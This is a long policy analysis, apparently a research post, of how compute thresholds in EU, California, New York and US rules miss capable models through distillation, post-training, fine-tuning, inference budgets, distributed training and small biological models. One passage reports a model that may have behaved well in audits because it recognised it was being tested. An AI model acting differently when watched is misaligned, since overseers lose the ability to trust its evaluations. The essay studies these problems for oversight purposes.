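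According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or 0.7% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could afford to cross the threshold many times over, but it did not need to do so for most of its models.

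The disclosure fits what Anthropic had said before. In early 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted Mollick's note about this on his blog. A model could be several times bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still fall short of 10^26.

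But Anthropic did not publish a total for any model. "Most" could leave out several models, including the strongest, and the company did not identify which of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. The statement covers released models, not the three more recent internal models whose losses Kaplan published. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the totals include post-training. It is less clear how the company treats models built by further training older ones, or whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

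If outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's compute, estimates of algorithmic progress based on their figures may be too low, because reaching a given score with 8 × 10^25 operations is stronger evidence of progress than reaching it with 3 × 10^26. Anthropic has concluded that the threshold for large developers should be lower, and since June has called for 10^25 operations.

### Whether the strongest models still use the most compute

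Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and reply that the most dangerous models still exceed them. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter responding to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the models below that threshold are more likely to be earlier versions of Opus.

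He also calculates how much compute a later, more efficient model would need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These figures are guesses, and such guesses are hard to get right. He had earlier put some Opus models at about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, and lowered his estimate after Anthropic's statement.

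Among models from the same developer and period, capability still increases with size. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's measure, two points above the smaller Opus 5.5. MIRI also found that models with more training compute did better at every level of inference compute. A developer with a fixed set of methods gets a better model by using more compute. The relationship does not hold across models from different years, or from developers with different methods, and a fixed legal threshold relies on those comparisons.

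Even on Nesov's figures, the threshold would not cover models like Fable 5 for long. If matching Fable 5 takes 10^26 operations now and the compute needed falls sixfold per year, it will take 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. The threshold would still have given governments an early warning, which is what Heim and Koessler mainly want from it, but the warning may be short. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This lag doesn't measure how much compute Z.ai used.

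International agreements worry backslashN more. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model with them. The less compute such a model needs, the more clusters governments would have to monitor.

More capable models do not always behave worse. Kaplan published results from automated audits of four models that went through the same post-training, and the larger models misbehaved less. On a scale where lower scores mean less misbehavior, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. If the pattern is real, size is a poor guide to which models will misbehave on their own,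 though a more capable model can still do more for someone who wants to misuse it.

### What developers would need to disclose

A list of each model's total training compute would settle whether the strongest Claude models exceed 10^26 operations. The developer would need to separate pre-training from post-training, include compute inherited from earlier models, explain how it counted operations, and cover internal models as well as released ones. It would also report each model's score on a shared measure of capability and its results on tests for dangerous abilities. A regulator could then check whether any model below the threshold matches or beats one above it on those abilities.

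To find out how quickly the threshold is going out of date, regulators would also need to know how well this year's methods perform with last year's compute, a comparison Davidson wants AI companies to publish. Repeating this comparison at several smaller scales would show whether the gains carry over to training runs that less wealthy developers could afford.

Companies have a reason to keep these figures secret. Anthropic has published its models' losses and capability scores, so anyone who also knew how much compute each model used could work out how efficient its methods are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this concern can restrict outside scrutiny. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

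Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute. It also describes plans for independent evaluators to work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its own risk staff. A breakdown of company-wide compute would not reveal how much was used to train any one model. The evaluators could check each model's total without publishing it, and report only which models are above 10^26 operations and whether any models below that threshold are as capable as those above it.

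## Capability gained outside the counted training run

Even if every developer published the total training compute of each model, the figures would leave out some of the computing that makes a model capable. A small model can learn from a larger one whose training compute is counted separately. Another company can train a model further after its release, and a user can run it longer on each task.

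In a 2025 analysis written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI identified three problems for laws that count compute. First, some operations add much more capability than others. Second, developers use compute on steps outside the usual count, such as running a larger model to produce training data. Third, what a model can do depends partly on the tools and compute available to it after release. These problems mattered less when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Regulators could respond to better pre-training methods by updating a threshold periodically, but Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough when the training process itself is changing.

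### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation uses computing operations at three stages. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, the teacher processes or generates training material, and a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the results.

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives 60% to "doctor", 30% to "nurse" and 10% to "surgeon", the student learns from this one example that all three words fit, whereas in ordinary text it would see only the word the author chose. With a good teacher, each training operation can therefore add more capability than it would with ordinary text.

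DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

A student model can also learn from text written by a larger model, without access to the larger model's probabilities. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training material for its phi-4 model. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Moonshot also used models to generate practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading rubrics.

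A company that teaches a student with its own larger model, as Meta did for two of its Llama 4 models, has the figures for all three sets of operations. A company that buys another developer's output knows how many tokens it bought, but usually not how much compute went into the teacher. The seller knows the teacher's compute, but may not know that its customer is training a student.

A reporting rule could close this gap by requiring the student's developer to name each teacher and state how many tokens it supplied. The teacher's developer would report its own training compute to the same regulator, which could then combine the two reports. The rule would have to cover only teachers the developer chose to use, because ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text that nobody can trace to a particular model.

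### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The developer normally does all of this itself.

A modest amount of training after pre-training can have a large effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%. On difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

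Using that extra 10% of compute for more pre-training would have cut loss by only about 0.5%, according to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is imperfect, however. Epoch AI is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published the compute for either. Some of the gain also comes from inference compute, because o1 writes much more before it answers. The tests consist of questions with definite answers, which suit reinforcement learning especially well.

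The threshold laws count reinforcement learning, but they give every operation equal weight. Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and none for reinforcement learning, while another uses 6 × 10^24 for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The second model has a lower total, 7.2 × 10^24, but would probably be much better at mathematics. A regulator could give reinforcement learning more weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, and it probably depends on how good the model was beforehand.

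This gap may shrink as developers use more compute for post-training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, reasoning training that began at 10% of pre-training compute would match it within five months. Such growth cannot continue for long, but while it lasts it raises the compute totals that laws count. The count is most misleading when a small amount of reinforcement learning produces a large gain in capability.

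The compute count also omits reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of responses to train one. OpenAI researchers partly credited their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong reward model and a "universal verifier".

Developers could separately report the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and reward-model training, along with scores on the same tests before and after post-training. Regulators would then not need to agree on a weight for each kind of operation, because they could see what each stage had added.

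### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it. Fine-tuning requires the same operations per token as pre-training but usually uses far fewer tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama on another billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/15,000 of its original training compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips would cost about $300.

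When a developer fine-tunes one of Meta's models, nearly all of the resulting model's general ability comes from Meta's original training. Fine-tuning can direct that ability toward one kind of work, as with StarCore, a small security model that outperformed larger general ones. It can also weaken the model's safeguards. In either case, a regulator can tell almost nothing from the added compute about how much the model's behavior has changed.

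Someone who fine-tunes a model may not know how much compute its original training used. If developers had to publish that figure with the weights, anyone modifying the model could add the compute they used to it. Companies that make large modifications could report the added compute and their test results, but such a reporting rule would rarely reach a hobbyist with a $300 budget. For small modifications, a more practical rule would require the original developer to fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks before release and report how much the model's abilities increased.

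### More computing for each task

After release, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. The user or the company hosting the model pays for this computation. With more of it, the model can follow a longer series of steps and correct its mistakes, or make several separate attempts to raise the chance that one succeeds.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much larger token budgets help models on a set of narrow hacking tasks. It estimated each model's 80% time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best models, a 20-fold increase in the budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.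 Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

About 8% of the hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

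More compute did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Hacking is therefore one of the areas where testing with a low compute budget is most likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Adding the operations a model performs during a task to its training total would make almost no difference. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so a 50-million-token task takes about 3.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of its training compute. A count of the operations performed for all users would be much larger, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was.

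Tools can also add capability without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to programming tools and makes them much better at writing software.

*Beyond Training* finds that neither the AI Act nor the 2023 US order attaches any duty to inference compute. It suggests that a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer may need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. These are illustrative figures that were not measured, and they look optimistic for difficult tasks. By MIRI's figure, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 25 times as much inference compute. If that ratio also held for a second tenfold cut, the model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 625 times as much.

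The token budget also matters for capability-based laws. Suppose a law covered every model with an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on hacking tasks. The best models AISI tested would fall well below that threshold at 2.5 million tokens and far exceed it at 50 million. A reporting rule should therefore require scores at several budgets, with the largest high enough to show whether performance has stopped rising. A developer that stopped earlier to save money would have to report that the score was still rising.

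### What counts toward the legal total

California and New York count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the first training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls this total cumulative. Post-training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

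The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. It does not have to count compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It also does not have to count compute used for research that helps only by teaching its staff something. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

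The table compares what goes into a model's total under the two approaches.

| Computing | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Yes, on the most natural reading | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Yes, including discarded samples |
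| Generating public synthetic data | Not mentioned | No |
| Training a teacher used for distillation | Not mentioned | No |
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | No |
| Inference after release | No | No |

Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this would be at least 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. The Commission chose a relative figure because training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a larger model.

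If the modifier can neither determine nor estimate the original model's total training compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If the original model has systemic risk and the modification exceeds the limit, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

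The one-third rule would miss some large changes. A company that gave someone else's model as much reinforcement learning, in proportion, as DeepSeek gave R1-Zero would be below the limit. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The figure is also only indicative. The criterion in principle is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so test results from before and after would be better evidence than the operation count.

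### New York's distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act was the only one of these laws to deal with distillation directly. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The original definition of distillation, also published by the New York State Senate, covered any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model that matched the larger one at hacking but was much worse at everything else might not have met this definition. A model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, with the larger model as judge, might not have met it either, since that is not usually called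 supervised learning.

The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer mention distillation, and Cooley also reports the removal. The act was not yet in force, so the clause never applied to any model.

### A student and its teacher

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher, and then 3 × 10^24 to train a student on the teacher's output. If a law counts only the student's run, the student is at 30% of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. If the law also counts a share *s* of the teacher's training, the total becomes:

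student's total = 3 × 10^24 + s × 2 × 10^26

| Share of the teacher's training | Student's total (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^24 | below | below |
| 10% | 2.3 × 10^25 | above | below |
| 50% | 1.03 × 10^26 | above | above |
| All | 2.03 × 10^26 | above | above |

The student crosses the European threshold if the share exceeds 3.5% and the American threshold if it exceeds 48.5%. The result therefore depends on which share is chosen, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

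If every student model is assigned all of its teacher's compute, even a tiny model that sorts customer emails counts as larger than 10^26 operations. If the teacher's compute is instead divided equally among its students, each student's total depends on how many others there are. With 20 students, the one in this example would have a total of 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which includes 10^25 from the teacher. With 100 students, the same model would have a total of 5 × 10^24, below the European threshold.

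California and New York do not appear to count any of the teacher's training unless the student began from the teacher's weights. New York's original clause was written to cover distillation, but it would have missed this student. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the teacher would have cost about $140 million, enough to be a frontier model, while the student would have cost only about $2.1 million, below the $5 million minimum.

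Whether the student crosses the European threshold depends on how much text the teacher generates. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^12 operations per token, so generating 1 trillion tokens of private training data adds 10^24 operations and brings the student's total to 4 × 10^24. If the developer instead generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, the student trains on the same amount of text, but its total rises to 1.3 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold.

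There is some dispute about how to treat student models that a developer makes from its own models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines as treating a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger original was one. That reading does not settle whether the variant has systemic risk. Under the guidelines' annex, a developer need not count the teacher's training compute, even if the teacher and student are legally the same model.

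The European Commission could still designate the student if tests showed it was dangerous enough. This power may extend to very small students, because the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

A regulator can learn about such a student without deciding what share of the teacher's compute to count toward it. The developer could separately report 3 × 10^24 operations for the student and 2 × 10^26 for the teacher, along with the number of tokens the teacher generated and both models' scores on the same dangerous-capability tests. If the student scored nearly as well as the teacher, its low operation count would not justify ignoring it.

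### When an ordinary business becomes a frontier developer

Counting earlier training can also cover the wrong companies. The Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses the open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count Alibaba's training operations, it might technically be a frontier developer. Because its revenue is well above $500 million, it would have the heaviest duties, though it does nothing to advance AI.

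Neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether a fine-tuned Qwen model exceeds 10^26 operations, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. The problem arises only if the original model's training compute was already near or above that threshold. Kimi K3's is probably well below it, so a company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 for customer service is unlikely to be covered.

Curl argues that if the law ignored the earlier training, companies such as Cursor (programming tools) and Harvey (legal tools) could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting all the training compute but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. He expected California's Department of Technology to be able to update the definition, but under SB 53 it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

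New York's law may already exclude Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, a company that adds a tiny amount of fine-tuning has not itself used 10^26 operations. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, and that New York borrowed its definition of a frontier developer from California. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

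If courts adopt the narrower reading, a modified model could still count as a frontier model while the developer who last modified it has no duties. The original developer would have reported on the model it released, but not on the version with new abilities.

Most of the uncertainty would go away if the company that trained the original weights reported the compute it used, and the company that modified them reported the compute it added. Airbnb would report a very small addition and a narrow purpose, and the state could leave it alone. The reports would clearly distinguish Airbnb from a company that had added 10^25 operations to the same weights to make the model better at programming.

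### Training spread across many sites

A developer can also train one model in several data centers at once. This doesn't change how much compute counts toward the legal threshold, but it makes the total harder for outsiders to check.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to split training across sites. A single site may not have enough electricity, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* disputes the common view that large pre-training runs need all their chips in one place. Companies could build smaller data centers near power plants with spare capacity and operate them as a single cluster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers a more radical version, in which thousands of small data centers or individuals pool their spare computing over the internet.

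Dean Ball warned in 2024 that decentralized training could make training runs less visible to the state. His Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, focused mainly on rules that would require data centers to identify customers doing very large training runs. If five cloud companies each handle a fifth of a run of 10^26 operations, each company records only 2 × 10^25 operations and can't tell from its own records that the whole run has reached the American threshold.

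Ball did not expect the leading American companies to hide their training this way, and he thought training on millions of home computers unlikely. Chips at different sites have to keep exchanging updates to the same parameters, and the speed of light in fiber-optic cables limits how quickly they can. He was also unsure whether training would work across data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips.

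*The Closing Window* considers distributed training as a way to train a dangerous model across many small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or, more intrusively, by monitoring smaller ones. Internet providers could look for unusual data transfers between sites, though a skilled developer might be able to disguise them.

Reporting is enough for developers that cooperate. The developer would give the regulator the total number of operations used for the model and list how many were performed at each site and cloud company involved. Each cloud company would confirm its own part under the same project identifier, and the regulator would check that the parts added up to the total. This would catch mistakes and understated totals, but not a developer that never reported the model and used hardware the regulator did not know about.

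## Specialised biological models and other small systems

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one of his objections was that the bill ignored small models built for a particular field. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered, he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), though he named no such model. He feared that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

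A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use. SB 1047 had no such condition, so it would have covered a large enough protein-design model, whereas SB 53 probably excludes such models whatever their size.

### What biological models do

Biologists write proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and DNA as strings of letters, so developers can train a model on them much as they would on text, by having it predict missing parts of a sequence. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the 2023 executive order was in force, describes the main uses. Some models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does. Others propose new proteins with a desired property or predict the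 effects of a mutation. Scientists use these models to develop drugs and vaccines, but someone could misuse the same abilities to make a disease more dangerous.

These models need far less compute than language models, mainly because they have less to learn and less data to learn from. A protein model doesn't need to learn history or programming, for example, and Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases together held about 7 billion protein sequences. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model with 100 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the number Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter Llama. Models that predict a single property need even less compute. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones.

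Small budgets are another reason biological models use relatively little compute. Academic groups build many of these models, and companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind were regularly using 10 to 100 times as much compute on other kinds of model. Protein language models have improved a great deal with scale, so their developers might well use more compute if they could afford it.

### ESM3 and Evo 2 against the thresholds

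ESM3, a model from EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) lists versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while users reach the other two through EvolutionaryScale's servers, which filter requests for safety.

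Sources disagree about which version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 for the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, gives 10^24 for the largest, which has 98 billion. Hopkins's account is far more plausible. Using that much compute on the smallest version would mean training on about 127 trillion tokens, or 165 passes through ESM3's 771 billion tokens of data, while the largest would make between two and three passes.

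The nonprofit Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model whose largest version has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained that version on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 per pass through the data | probably below | below | below |
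| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | above | below | below |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | above | below | below |

The three larger models have enough parameters to meet the 2023 order's "tens of billions" condition, but they were probably too specialized to meet the full definition. All four used far fewer than 10^26 operations, and Evo 2 used about a forty-fifth of that number. The open version of ESM3 would have needed more than 15 passes through the data to reach even 10^23.

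Biological models may eventually exceed the general compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold per year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 6-fold. If compute grew at the central rate from Evo 2's level at its release in February 2025, a biological model would reach 10^26 operations in early 2028. The state laws might still not cover that model, because it would not be general-purpose.

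### Why the 2023 order had a separate threshold

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was set for general models, and no biological model came close to it. Lowering it to 10^23 for every model would have covered models as small as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences let the government monitor the largest models in one sensitive field without requiring reports on hundreds of chatbots.

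The order did not explain why it chose 10^23 operations, but the figure was close to the largest training runs in the field at the time. Epoch AI found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it sixfold and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a run of that size would cost about $70,000. A $200,000 safety evaluation would have cost almost three times as much, so a light requirement such as reporting was more proportionate.

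The word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting rule. Meta's Galactica-120B was trained with more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included biological sequences but was mostly text, so it probably did not qualify. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could have every known protein sequence in its training data and the data could still be mostly non-biological. Such a model might match or outperform the smaller biological models that had to be reported.

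When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the federal government lost its only compute-based way to learn about these models during development. Evo 2 came out a month later. The loss was limited because the order required only reports and placed its duties on companies, while many biological models come from universities, research institutes or other countries. None of the three state laws has a replacement threshold.

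European law has a different gap. ESM3's largest version exceeds the threshold of 10^23 operations in the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, but under those guidelines such a model should also be able to generate language, images or video. Hopkins proposes that the Commission either count protein sequences as a language or accept that a model can be general within biology. Qureshi and colleagues note that Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating smaller models, includes biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the Commission can only apply those criteria to a model that already counts as general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated. Lowering the European threshold from 10^25 operations would not change this.

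### The 2025 risk index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they built it. The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, through a literature search, expert suggestions and a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 with potentially advanced capabilities and chose 57 of those to assess, aiming for a variety of tasks and designs.

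They scored each of the 57 tools on capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 as "Amber", calling for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

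The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57 assessed but only about 1% of all those found. The team chose the 57 because they looked advanced, so the 23% does not describe biological tools in general. The scores are also judgments about what the tools could contribute to misuse, and do not measure whether anyone could cause more harm with them.

The index supports Newsom's argument only indirectly. Zakaria observes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data, so a high-concern tool could easily fall below a general threshold. But *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues) notes that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed, so outsiders cannot look up their training compute or count how many would exceed 10^23 operations. RAND could publish how many tools in each color group are above and below that threshold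 without naming any of them.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold would need better records. Epoch AI's database of biological models has compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 models it lists. Any one country's law would also cover only some developers, since the 57 tools came from 24 countries.

RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will assess new tools continuously. It will publish summaries, give trusted government users more detail, and include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported steady, incremental progress in biological tools in its spring 2026 review, so the 2025 scores are already somewhat out of date.

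### Do these tools need experts and laboratories?

A common reply is that a biological model is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its output or do the laboratory work. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in a 2025 paper that current tools, though highly capable, were unlikely to add to real-world biological risk. Qureshi and colleagues also cite other researchers who expect AI to help attackers substantially.

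Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgments subjective. An attacker has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. If each step independently succeeded half the time, the whole attempt would succeed about 0.8% of the time. If a tool raised four of the chances to 70%, the total would rise to 3%, nearly four times as high. But if one of the other three steps succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the total would stay below 0.01% even with the tool.

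So the reply is right about a person with no laboratory and no way to get one. It is much weaker for a trained scientist or a state program, because the tool may help with the steps they find hardest. Hopkins makes a related distinction between language models, which may let more people attempt an attack, and biological models, which could make the worst attacks more severe.

General AI systems may also supply some of the missing expertise. An earlier RAND study found that the language models of its time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack, but those models were much less capable than current ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that can already choose and run biological tools for a user, which may lower the expertise required. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate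 risk of misuse. Users would still need a laboratory and the practical skills to work in it, which an agent can't provide.

This combination is hard to handle for any law that classifies models one at a time. A biological model may be hard for a novice to use, and a general model may know too little biology to be dangerous alone. A developer that tests its general model without giving it biological tools could miss what the two can do together. The risk assessments that California requires would be more informative if testers connected the model to the best openly available biological tools.

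The need for expertise does not support a compute threshold either, because a large protein model requires the same laboratory as a small one and is not necessarily easier or harder to use.

### Training data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Models of the same size can be more or less dangerous depending on their training data. Moonshot AI provided a rare direct comparison in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new open-weight model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments, but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

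Moonshot tested the result on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, similar version without the data cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. As a result, it did worse than V4.1-Flash, a model with roughly a quarter as many parameters that it would otherwise have beaten. A parameter count would not distinguish the two versions of K3.1 Pro, and a compute count would hardly do so.

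The cuts did not make the model safe, however. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so additional post-training improved its performance far more than removing data reduced it. Hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

Data removal may work better in biology, where a model has less general skill to compensate for the missing data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model did poorly on some related predictions. But further training on such data later restored part of the missing ability, and anyone with the data and the open weights could try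 the same.

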